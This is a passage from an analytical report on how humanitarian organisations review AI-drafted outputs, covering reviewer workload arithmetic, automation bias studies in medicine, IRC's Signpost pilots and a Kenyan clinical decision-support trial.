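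Neither survey measured how long respondents spent checking AI outputs or how many errors they caught, so the large rise in the share who believe that AI improves efficiency doesn't show whether review is working. Respondents who check every draft carefully may still save time overall, but they would save even more if they stopped checking, and in either case they would agree that AI has made them more efficient.

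The 29.8% result for agents also needs care, because it does not show how many aid workers use software that acts without approval. The 2026 questionnaire offered "custom-built agents" as an option, with examples such as those made in Microsoft Copilot Studio. In the webinar that presented the early results, the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *Beyond the hype* (2026), the organisers said they did not yet know whether respondents' agents only looked through shared files, sent emails or did something more substantial. Users can check what an agent finds in a folder, but they may not be able to check an email before an agent sends it.

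Most AI use is individual and relies on commercial products such as ChatGPT, and 45% of respondents in 2026 said that their organisation had no AI policy. In the webinar, Nayid Orozco of Data Friendly Space described employees who pay for a subscription themselves and use it daily without their managers' knowledge. Such an employee is the only reviewer of the drafts she asks for, and she decides each time how much to check. Her manager cannot work out coverage, c, because he does not know how many outputs there are.

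Local organisations seem most exposed. They had the highest daily AI use in the 2026 survey, yet only 13% of their respondents reported a policy, against 31% in international charities and 39% in UN agencies. ALNAP's evidence suggests that local groups also suffered some of the worst staff losses. The two findings come from different samples, so they do not prove that the organisations using AI most also lost the most reviewers, but the overlap is worrying. A written policy could at least require staff to declare which outputs they use and who checked them, though it would not supply reviewers.

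### The missing workload figures

Measuring a reviewer's workload requires knowing how many outputs one person checks in an hour under field conditions, and how many are waiting when she stops. Descriptions of aid tools often omit these figures. At the same webinar, Rebecca Chandiru of the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, which organises volunteers to map places for aid work, described fAIr, a service in which local users train a model to recognise buildings and roads in aerial or satellite images. Human mappers then validate the features it predicts. The AI step is optional and comes before people collect data in the field, so later work may also reveal mistakes. Chandiru gave no figures for features checked per mapper or for a validation backlog.

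Orozco said that GANNET, Data Friendly Space's analysis tool, had cut the time from raw data to useful analysis from about two weeks to a couple of hours in places such as Sudan and Myanmar. This is the developer's own figure, and it does not separate the analysts' checking from the rest of the work. If checking takes most of that time, a team producing five analyses a day needs up to ten hours of skilled attention, but if it takes only a few minutes, it is unclear what an analyst could verify.

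Counts of projects are even less help. UN organisations had more than 700 AI pilots, according to a report covering 2024 and 2025 cited in *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises* (Smith, 2026), but these could produce a handful of outputs a day or many thousands. Sameer Chauhan, who directs the UN's shared computing centre, told Smith that very few pilots reach completion or achieve the hoped-for results.

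The missing figures matter more because of how organisations budget for AI. Magan Naidoo, the World Food Programme's chief data officer, told Smith that a service which finds people's records from their photographs lets the agency spend some of its budget on other things. This is a sensible aim when money is so short. But an organisation that moves the savings elsewhere before measuring how much checking a tool needs may have already spent the money it needed for reviewers' time.

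A team could collect the basic numbers itself by keeping a simple log for a week or two. Reviewers would note how many outputs arrive, how long each one takes to review, and how many remain at the end of the day. They would record times for approvals and corrections separately because a correction can take several times as long. The same log would work for volunteers who validate buildings on a map and for health help desk moderators who read drafted replies to pregnant women.

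### An illustrative day with two reviewers

Without measured workloads, an example with illustrative figures can at least show which numbers matter. An information service receives 200 requests in a day, and a model drafts a reply to each. Two staff members can each spend four hours reviewing, or 480 minutes in total. Checking a reply takes 2 minutes. If the reviewer finds an error, looking up the right answer and rewriting the reply takes another 10 minutes.

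As in the earlier example, a quarter of the drafts are wrong (e = 0.25) and reviewers catch 80% of the errors (d = 0.8). They therefore find errors in 20% of the drafts they read. If k is the time for a check and f the extra time for a correction, the average time per draft is

t = k + e·d·f = 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 minutes

This ignores any time spent changing sound replies. With T minutes of reviewing available and N drafts, coverage is

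c = T / (N·t) = 480 / (200 × 4) = 0.6

or 1 if the result is higher than that. The team gets through 120 replies, and 80 remain. To review all 200 it would need 800 minutes, so it would have to find two more colleagues with four free hours, or at least most of two.

If the same two people wrote every reply themselves at 7 minutes each, they would finish 68. Reviewing AI drafts still lets them answer about three quarters more people, which is close to the productivity gain of nearly 70% that the International Rescue Committee reports for Signpost.

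That advantage depends on checks being quick. If the reviewer has to look up each address in a directory or phone the office, and a check takes 5 minutes instead of 2, the average rises to 7 minutes per reply, the team clears 68 replies again, and the drafts save no time. (If staff would need the same phone call to write a reply unaided, that would take longer too, and the drafts might keep some of their advantage.) The gain also disappears if checks stay at 2 minutes but reviewers have to correct half of the drafts. A tool can therefore save time on questions with stable answers but not on questions about this week's prices.

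What happens to the 80 remaining replies matters more than anything else in the example. If the service sends them unchecked, the formula for remaining errors gives, per 1,000 replies:

1,000 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) + 1,000 × 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.02 = 130 + 9 = 139

The last figure in the second term, 2%, is the spoiling rate. Full coverage would leave 65 errors per 1,000 replies, compared with 250 with no review. On this day, about 28 of the 200 people receive a wrong reply. Twenty of them are among the 80 whose replies nobody read, so training reviewers to read more carefully could help only the other eight.

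| What the team does | People answered that day | People left waiting | Wrong replies sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends every draft unchecked | 200 | 0 | 50 |
| Checks 120 and sends the other 80 unchecked | 200 | 0 | about 28 |
| Checks 120 and holds the other 80 | 120 | 80 | about 8 |
| Checks all 200 with 800 minutes of reviewing | 200 | 0 | 13 |
| Writes replies without AI | 68 | 132 | depends on the staff |

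Holding the unchecked replies lets through the fewest wrong answers, but it makes people wait. If 200 requests arrive every day, the queue grows by 80 a day. After ten working days, 800 people are waiting, and someone who writes in then will wait almost seven working days for an answer. By that time, the appointment they asked about may have passed. The queue won't clear unless the team finds more reviewing time, reduces the number of drafts or sends some unchecked. It is better to decide which in advance than to wait until the queue is unmanageable.

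If one of the two reviewers leaves or is ill for a week, coverage drops from 0.6 to 0.3 and the remaining errors rise from 139 to about 195 per 1,000, assuming that the service still sends everything. Coverage also halves if requests double after a flood. A test in a quiet month with both reviewers present would measure performance under the easiest conditions.

A better model reduces both the number of errors and the time reviewers spend correcting them. If only 10% of the drafts are wrong, the average time per reply falls to 2.8 minutes, the team clears 171 replies, and about 47 errors remain per 1,000. For a team that cannot hire, improving the tool or the documents it uses may help more than asking reviewers to be more careful. However, the calculation assumes that reviewers stay equally alert, and they may become less alert as they meet fewer errors.

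### Why rushing is hard to judge

The two reviewers could instead try to review all 200 replies. They would have 2.4 minutes per reply for both checking and correcting. If they still caught 80% of the 50 errors, the 40 corrections would take 400 of their 480 minutes. That would leave 80 minutes for checking, or 24 seconds per reply instead of the 2 minutes a check takes. Reviewers could not be expected to catch as many errors with only 24 seconds to verify an address and a fee.

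In practice, the catch rate would probably fall, making the number of completed reviews misleading. Each missed error saves the reviewer 10 minutes of correction. If the team catches only 40% of the errors, corrections take 200 minutes, which leaves 84 seconds for each check, and the team still marks all 200 replies as reviewed by the end of the day. The reviewers would have caught 20 errors, fewer than the 24 they would have caught by checking 120 replies properly, but a manager who sees only that all 200 were reviewed would conclude that the team had solved its problem.

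Rushing through all 200 drafts may still be the better choice. If the catch rate falls to about 50% and the spoiling rate stays the same, rushing leaves 139 errors per 1,000, as many as checking 120 drafts and releasing the other 80 unchecked. Rushing allows just under 70 seconds per check, so it is better only if these reviewers can catch more than half of the errors in these drafts in that time. That seems plausible for errors visible in the text, such as two different fees for the same permit, but not for an outdated address, unless the directory is already open on the screen.

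The spoiling rate could change as well, since a hurried reviewer may "correct" a fee that was right. Time pressure can affect judgement in other ways, so a team cannot work out the catch rate of rushed review from its staffing figures. It has to measure the rate with people reviewing at their real working speed.

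## How does automation bias change what a reviewer catches?

A reviewer who has enough time, knows the subject and can open an independent source may still approve a wrong draft. One reason is automation bias, which makes her too ready to accept the system's output. It lowers her catch rate even for errors she could have seen. If, for example, 30% of the errors in a batch are invisible to her and she catches 60% of the rest, her overall catch rate is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

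The measurements come from experiments in medicine and online data work, not from humanitarian organisations. The experiment closest to aid work took place in Pakistan, whose health system is short of specialists.

### How a draft steers the check

Suppose a nurse reviews replies for a health help desk. A woman eight months pregnant writes that she has a bad headache and swollen hands. The model's draft attributes her symptoms to the hot weather and recommends rest and water. If the nurse had read only the message, she might have thought of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition with high blood pressure, and asked about blurred vision. After reading the draft, she is more likely to ask whether heat could explain the symptoms. It has been hot all week, so she approves the reply.

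The nurse started from the draft and didn't move far enough from it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes this as anchoring, or giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. She also looked less for evidence against the draft. Once she was asking whether heat could cause a headache, she had no reason to ask about the woman's eyesight.

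She is also inclined to approve the draft because it takes less effort. Approving it takes one click, but if she doubts it, she has to write back to the woman, perhaps phone a midwife, and then write a new reply. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) draws on survey research for the principle that people try to keep mental effort low and may accept a suggestion without evaluating it thoroughly. Another of the paper's principles is that people expect a system to follow some logic, so they are slow to suspect a random mistake.

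AI advice helps more in some medical tasks than in others, perhaps because some advice takes less effort to check. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of doctors who use AI, points out that when software marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can check it by looking at the spot. Checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis independently. Sánchez presents this explanation as a hypothesis, but it fits the nurse's situation well. She could check a clinic's opening hours in seconds, whereas she would have to think through the case herself to check the advice about the headache.

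Automation bias also affects what reviewers notice when the software flags nothing. In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammography cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The experiment was small and used an unusually high share of AI errors, but it suggests that when a tool highlights the doubtful parts of a draft, a reviewer may read the unmarked parts less carefully than she would have read a plain draft.

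People also make this mistake with advice from other people. Sánchez describes another experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, presented as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A supervisor who checks a junior colleague's drafts could therefore be anchored too, although she will usually check far fewer drafts than someone reviewing AI outputs.

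### Forty-four doctors in Pakistan

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial designed to measure automation bias among doctors who use ChatGPT. The trial ran from 20 June to 15 August 2025 with 44 doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan, who took part in person or by video. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

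Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources. The recommendations were free of errors for 22 of the doctors, while the other 22 received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three assessors who did not know which group a doctor belonged to then scored the doctor's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

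| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% CI −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% CI −26.6 to −10.0) |

The results come from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, which is why they are larger than the 11.6 and 14.4 points that plain subtraction gives.

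The comparison group also had AI advice, so the trial measured how much worse doctors did when some of the advice was wrong than when all of it was right. It didn't test whether doctors with partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done without AI. Even Qazi's own summary of a talk, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), wrongly describes the loss as relative to unassisted physicians.

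They may even have done better. In a separate trial of 58 doctors, described by LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works, doctors using GPT-4o scored 71% on diagnostic reasoning and those using conventional resources scored 43%. Scores from separate trials are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough that the later trial does not give good reason to think automation bias cancels the benefit of AI.

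The averages also combine the three flawed cases with the three sound ones. If the planted errors did no harm outside their own cases, the whole loss falls on the flawed cases and is twice as large there as the average loss across all six. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis would then have been correct, despite the wrong advice, in about 62% of the flawed cases by the plain averages, or 54% by the adjusted difference. The assumption may be wrong, because a doctor who spotted one planted error might have begun to distrust the sound advice as well.

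Only about 70% of doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on those who read a flawed recommendation was therefore probably larger than the group average. An aid worker who reviews drafted replies, by contrast, has to read the AI's draft.

The trial does not show whether the 20-hour course helped. As Sánchez notes, every participant had taken it, so the trial could not compare trained with untrained doctors. These doctors still showed automation bias after a fairly long course. Only about a third of respondents to the humanitarian survey of January 2026 had received any AI training from their organisation. Qazi's team has since turned to warnings that accompany the advice.

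### When a correction takes more work

Beck and colleagues tested the effect of effort with 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through an online platform for paid tasks. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and was asked whether the value shown above each table, supposedly extracted by an AI, was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves and modelled the errors on ones LLMs had made in earlier work.

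Half the participants only had to mark a value as wrong, while the others also had to enter the right one. The group with the extra work made fewer corrections, accepting more wrong values but also rejecting fewer right ones. Its overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the other group, and this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for other characteristics of the participants.

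The extra work made reviewers less likely to correct the model's errors (the catch rate), but also less likely to make correct values wrong (the spoiling rate). The two effects roughly cancelled out in an experiment where four of the seven scored values were wrong. Spoiling matters more when a model is wrong only 2% of the time, so a reviewer who leaves more drafts alone could miss more of the model's mistakes but still reduce the total number of errors.

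The kind of error mattered much more than the extra work. Participants corrected 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and caught about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of errors that they had to understand the task's rules to recognise, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% accepted a correct value that looked wrong to anyone without specialist knowledge, so lack of knowledge led participants to reject a correct answer as well as miss errors.

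They spent about as long on wrong values (54 seconds on average) as on correct ones (55 seconds). A manager might therefore learn little from review times about how carefully people are checking.

Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it, but they also rejected more correct values. In an aid organisation, an employee who likes a chatbot enough to pay for it herself may therefore be less likely than a sceptical colleague to notice its mistakes. Offering a small bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants had no meaningful effect.

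The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so its results cannot separate the effect of automation bias from the difficulty of the tables. Some people would have misread the emissions rules whatever the AI suggested. The experiment was also short, with ten tables per person, and the researchers acknowledge that tiredness might change the results in a longer task.

### What time pressure and experience change

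Rosbach and colleagues compared 28 pathology experts' judgements with and without AI. The experts first estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with a real AI model's prediction on the screen. The predictions were very accurate for about half the images and substantially wrong for the rest. In each round, the experts had only ten seconds per image for half the images.

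A simple ratio describes how far a person moves towards advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI predicts 40% and her final estimate is 30%, the AI's prediction has a weight of 0.5. In a statistical model covering all the images, the experts' earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's predictions had a weight of 0.44.

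Moving halfway can be reasonable, because the average of two independent estimates is often better than either one. The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points when they had one. But the experts also moved towards the predictions that were wrong. They gave poor predictions less weight than good ones, but couldn't disregard them completely.

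In the example above, the move from 20% to 30% matters because some DNA tests need at least 25% tumour cells. If the true figure is 20%, the pathologist has moved from the correct side of that threshold to the wrong one, and the test may miss a mutation that would affect the patient's treatment. Of the 560 assessments made with AI, 38 (about 7%) went from right to wrong in this way after a wrong prediction. In another 29, the AI helped an expert go from wrong to right. Average accuracy improved even though slightly more of the switches to the AI's answer went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

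The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it doesn't measure how often the experts missed an AI error. A miss rate would be a share of only the cases in which the AI was wrong. Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimates of tumour cells vary a lot, and nobody repeated the task without AI to show how many experts would have changed their minds anyway.

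Estimates went from right to wrong 19 times with the time limit and 19 times without it. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it, though this difference is uncertain with only 19 cases in each group. Over all images, the weight of the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues add that a countdown differs from the pressure of a long queue, and that earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether hurried people rely on automation more or less.

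For a short-staffed team, this result applies most directly to reviews of quantities, such as the number of people displaced from a district. A wrong estimate might pull a hurried reviewer further from the truth. An office address is either right or wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how much less often a rushed reviewer would catch errors in facts of that kind.

People with more experience relied slightly less on the AI. So did people who were more confident in their own unaided estimates, though the evidence for this was borderline. Experts who felt confident while using the AI relied on it more. This could mean that confidence makes people less careful, or that agreeing with the AI makes them feel confident. In either case, asking a reviewer how sure she is about a draft she approved is a poor substitute for checking the draft.

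An older, widely known mammography experiment produced a far more dramatic result. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose work Sánchez reviews, showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion, supposedly from an AI, of how suspicious the image was. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
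|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures show that skilled people can be misled, but they are not a reliable estimate for real clinics. The researchers made up the AI and its suggestions, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The radiologists also knew that no patient would suffer from a mistake. As in the Pakistan trial, part of each gap arises because correct suggestions helped.

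### Evidence against a universal bias

Other researchers have found little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) covers 37 user studies of AI systems that help people analyse data and make decisions. The results conflicted, even among studies of experts in their own field who only had to accept or reject one recommendation. Researchers who found the bias disagreed about its size and causes.

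Differences in what people know probably explain some of the conflict. Ziadeh and Knoche report that experts in a field depend less on a system's explanation of a particular recommendation because they can reach a decision from the raw data. A doctor who can read the patient's results directly can check the AI's recommendation against them. This is consistent with the findings that experienced pathologists relied less on AI and experienced radiologists got better results. But the very experienced radiologists still did badly with wrong suggestions, so saying that expertise protects people would go too far.

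Results from ordinary clinical work can also differ from those of experiments with planted errors. The trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment with notes by doctors who had not. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets apart, and there were no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot, but weaker evidence about whether they caught its errors, because similar notes do not show how the doctors responded when the chatbot was wrong.

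People can also reject advice that would have helped them. Sánchez recounts a trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on complex cases, compared with 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little, but one explanation Goh and colleagues proposed is that they dismissed correct suggestions. Clinicians in Kenya sometimes ignored sound advice in everyday practice. The pathologists, too, seemed reluctant to accept predictions that contradicted their first judgement, whether or not the predictions were right. Telling reviewers to trust AI less could therefore lead them to accept fewer wrong suggestions but reject more correct ones.

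### Why rare errors are easier to miss

A reviewer can also miss an error because errors have become rare. Unlike anchoring, this would happen even if she had no particular trust in the machine. In experiments on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Reviewing text is a different task, but there are good reasons to expect a similar effect.

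The main one is that a doubtful sign means less when most drafts are sound. Suppose, for illustration, that a reply looks slightly odd and that wrong replies look this odd six times as often as correct ones. The odds that this reply is wrong are then

odds = 6 × e / (1 − e)

where e is the share of replies that are wrong. If e is 25%, the odds are 2 to 1, or a 67% chance of an error, and the reviewer should obviously stop and check. If e is 2%, the chance is only 11%, and she would investigate about eight sound replies for each wrong one she found. With a queue waiting, it is reasonable for her to let more odd-looking replies pass, and her catch rate falls as a result. It would be less reasonable if the reply concerned a medicine dose, because an 11% chance of a dangerous dose is well worth a phone call.

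A reviewer gets less practice and less reward for staying alert when the model makes fewer errors. If 25% of drafts are wrong and she catches 80% of the errors, she finds one error in every five drafts. If 2% are wrong and her catch rate stays the same, she finds one in about 63 drafts. At two minutes per draft, that takes roughly two hours, most of it spent checking drafts that were correct.

As models improve, their remaining errors may also become harder to recognise. Suppose half of a model's errors are swapped digits and half take knowledge of the rules to spot. At the catch rates from the emissions experiment, 82% and 31% respectively, reviewers would catch 56.5% of errors overall. If a new version no longer swaps digits, the overall rate would drop to 31%, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

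If reviewers catch a smaller share of a better model's errors, harm does not necessarily increase, because there are fewer errors to catch. In the illustrative case of 1,000 replies, 25% of them wrong, a person who reviews every reply and catches 80% of the errors misses 50. The table gives the catch rate at which a better model would also leave 50 errors. It excludes errors that reviewers introduce.

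| Share of drafts wrong | Errors per 1,000 drafts | Catch rate that leaves 50 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 250 | 80% |
| 20% | 200 | 75% |
| 10% | 100 | 50% |
| 5% | 50 | 0% |

A modest improvement in the model is riskier than a large one. Suppose 25% of drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those, so 5% of drafts go out wrong. If the share of wrong drafts falls to 20% but reviewers relax and their catch rate drops below 75%, more wrong replies go out than before. If the share falls below 5%, fewer go out even if reviewers catch nothing. But review then adds little protection against the remaining errors, and a manager who still assumes an 80% catch rate will overestimate how safe the service is.

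The experiments described so far are a poor guide to this situation because they included so many errors. The flawed advice in Pakistan affected half of each doctor's cases, and in the emissions task four of the seven scored values were wrong. In practice, a reviewer might see 50 sound drafts between errors and trust the model more after each sound draft. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on algorithms that had performed well. But in their own experiment, it made no difference whether the first three values were all correct or all wrong. Three values may be too few to form a habit, and months of good drafts could have a stronger effect.

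Reviewers' skills may also fade. Sánchez describes four Polish endoscopy centres that began to use AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients' procedures during the three months before its introduction and 22.4% during the three months after. This was a before-and-after comparison, so another change, such as in the mix of patients, may have contributed to the drop. A similar loss of skill would matter most among aid workers who stop writing their own replies and only approve drafts, because they need the same knowledge to recognise a bad draft.

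Some combinations of people and AI work well even when targets are rare. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 women, also covered by Sánchez, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI, so the additional detections did not come with a rise in missed cases. But a screening programme has specialists, follow-up records and a narrow question to answer about each image, while an aid information service often has none of these.

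### What carries over to aid staff

Aid workers often know the place where they work better than the subject of the draft they are reviewing. A volunteer in a Sudanese town may know at once that a draft sends people to a clinic that closed last month. Automation bias should be weakest for this kind of error, because she has seen that the clinic is closed and can reject the draft without weighing the model's authority against her own. If the same draft gives the wrong dose of a malaria drug, she may have only a vague doubt to set against it. She is then closer to the people who missed most of the errors that required them to understand the rules.

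Drafts are particularly risky when the volunteer knows only some of the facts in them. After correcting the name of the clinic, she may feel that she has checked the whole reply. The experiments do not test this directly, but they give reason to worry, because people spent no longer on wrong answers than on right ones, and those who felt most confident with the AI relied on it most.

An aid reviewer's working conditions probably increase the bias. The Pakistani doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case, far more than a reviewer with a long queue can spend on a reply. The pathologists had already judged each image without AI, whereas an aid reviewer may see the model's answer before forming her own view. But she knows that a real person will act on the reply, which may make her more careful than someone diagnosing invented patients. It could also make her more deferential if she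 fears blame for overruling the system.

The percentages from these experiments cannot be used as an aid team's catch rate. But the experiments do give a reason to divide the work when a reply mentions both a clinic and a drug dose. The volunteer can confirm that the clinic is open, while a health worker should check the dose.

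## What happened when front-line staff worked with AI advice?

In the experiments on automation bias, researchers planted errors in the advice, and nobody's health depended on the result. Staff in working services deal with real people and can usually ignore the AI's advice. Staff in the best-measured case, a trial in Kenyan clinics, ignored a lot of sound advice. The closest evidence from aid work comes from Signpost, IRC's information service, but its published figures give more detail about the AI's drafts than about what reviewers did with them.

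### The Signpost pilots

Signpost's moderators, many of them displaced people themselves, have given one-to-one guidance to nearly 591,000 people. Before IRC gave any clients access to an AI assistant, it tested the assistant for six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya, according to Annan, who leads its research. Moderators and protection officers scored the answers, and the pass rate rose from 52% to 77%. The share of answers a reviewer would have to repair therefore fell by more than half, from 48% to 23%.

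IRC still decided not to let the assistant answer alone. Staff reviewed every response, and the most sensitive questions never reached the model. Withholding those questions was probably as important as the review, because a tired moderator could not then approve a bad draft about, say, a threat of violence. Withholding them may also mean that the 77% applies only to the easier questions.

Signpost's four criteria cover tone, relevance, safety and honest expectations but not accuracy, so an answer could pass and still be factually wrong. Annan mentions only three criteria, and the framework began with three. If the fourth was added during the pilots, the early and late pass rates are not fully comparable.

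Staff also reported working about 70% faster, which IRC describes as a rise of nearly 70% in productivity. This could mean that moderators handled 70% more replies an hour, which would cut a 10-minute reply to about 6 minutes, or that each reply took 70% less time, which would cut it to 3. IRC's wording fits the first reading better. The figure is self-reported, and timing the work might have given a different one.

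Both accounts are summaries from the organisation that ran the pilots. They leave out how many answers the moderators scored, how often two scorers agreed, and how the results varied by language. According to ABC News, the project was working in 11 languages in its early phase, so an overall 77% could combine 90% in one language with 50% in another. Data.org, which helped to fund the work, reports 9,202 people served and 99% uptime on its project page, *International Rescue Committee (IRC)*, but neither figure measures whether the answers were right.

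The most important missing figure is the quality of the replies that people eventually received. With a draft pass rate of 77%, moderators would send out no substandard replies if they corrected every failed draft, but 23 in every hundred if they approved everything. The pilots are therefore good evidence that the drafts needed review, but they don't show what share of the failed drafts moderators caught. Signpost planned to compare the quality of AI-generated information with that of information from people, which would be fairer than using a pass rate alone because moderators working without AI make mistakes too.

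### From drafts to direct answers

Signpost's work plan for the first half of 2025 included a "go/no-go" test to decide when an AI agent could answer people without a moderator. Signpost planned to study where the pilot answers had failed and set standards for when the AI should respond and when it should defer to a person. It also aimed to cut the time people spent on evaluation by 80% by having software do much of the scoring. Automated scoring needs checking too. When Respond Crisis Translation tested chatbots in refugees' languages, an automated judge missed many of the problems that linguists found.

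In July 2026 IRC began a pilot in Mexico in which agents do answer people directly. Cisco's *Connecting People to Humanitarian Assistance With Responsible AI* (2026), an account by one of Signpost's funders, describes the process. All messages arrive in one queue, where an agent identifies the topic and assesses the risk. The agent can then do one of three things:

- answer the person without involving staff;
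- answer, but flag the conversation for someone to review later;
- leave a sensitive case unanswered and flag it for a person to take over immediately.

Most people now get a first response in under ten seconds, whereas the small team could previously take hours or even days to answer everyone. Luis Alberto Tejeda Carrasco, who led the first phase of the pilot, recalls a mother, a grandmother and a child who had just arrived in Mexico City with nowhere to stay. With information from the agent, they reached one of the city's largest shelters the same day. This is one story, chosen by people who support the project, but a fair assessment has to count such gains because families are also harmed if they spend two nights on the street waiting for a carefully reviewed reply.

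When nobody approves a reply, the person asking depends on the agent to recognise a risky conversation. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 messages need a person and the agent recognises 95 of them. Staff would see 95 sensible referrals and might conclude that the triage was working well. The other five messages would get automatic answers that no member of staff would read unless the agent had flagged the conversation for another reason. Cisco reports response times for the pilot but no error rate, so it is too early to say whether the agents are reliable enough for this role.

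### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether advice from an LLM improved outcomes for patients at Penda Health, which runs private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinics operate where doctors are scarce, though they are not humanitarian clinics. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the OECD average. In Kenya, clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, often provide primary care without a senior colleague to consult.

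The tool, AI Consult, is built into the electronic patient record. As a clinical officer enters her notes, diagnosis and treatment plan, OpenAI's model GPT-4o automatically comments on them. A green signal means it found no problem, yellow a minor one, and red a critical concern. She can accept, change or ignore the suggestions, and Penda offered no reward for following them.

At Signpost, the model writes and a person checks. In the Kenyan clinics, the model checked the clinical officer's work, and she decided what to do with its comments. A moderator saves effort by approving the AI's draft, while a clinical officer saves effort by leaving her own plan as it is. If people avoid extra work, as they did in the emissions experiment, moderators will tend to accept too much from the AI and clinical officers too little.

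A statistician randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. If each officer had instead used the tool for only some patients, she might have applied what she learned from it to the others. Between 22 April and 16 July 2025, the researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and telephoned them on days 3 and 14. Six experienced Kenyan family physicians then judged whether treatment had failed, without knowing which officers had used the AI. Treatment counted as a failure if, for example, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency care or had received an inappropriate prescription.

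Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the comparison group. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a value below 1 means the odds of failure were lower in the AI group. Without adjustment, the ratio was about 1.08, meaning the odds were slightly higher in the AI group.

The direction changes because the adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between officers. The two groups had very different mixes of clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without, while at Pipeline 90 saw an officer with AI and 585 saw one without. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw percentages partly reflect which clinics the patients attended.

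Even after adjustment, the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that the AI helped. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. The results make a benefit that large look unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller one.

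The officers' notes improved much more clearly. In a sample of 2,000 consultations, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI, and the odds for the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes rose by almost the same amount. The interface let officers copy parts of the model's suggestions into the record, so the better notes may partly reflect the model's wording. Measures of what officers did changed less, and the groups did not differ significantly in correct antibiotic use or in starting treatment for high blood pressure. An organisation that judges an AI tool by the quality of the documents staff produce with it may therefore overestimate how much the tool improves what staff do.

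The tool cost about four US cents per patient to run and hardly slowed the officers down, with a median consultation of 11 minutes in both groups. Penda already audited its clinics and gave officers regular feedback, which probably left less room for improvement. A refugee camp clinic with no such system might gain more from the same advice, but it might also be less able to act on that advice, for instance if the recommended test is not available.

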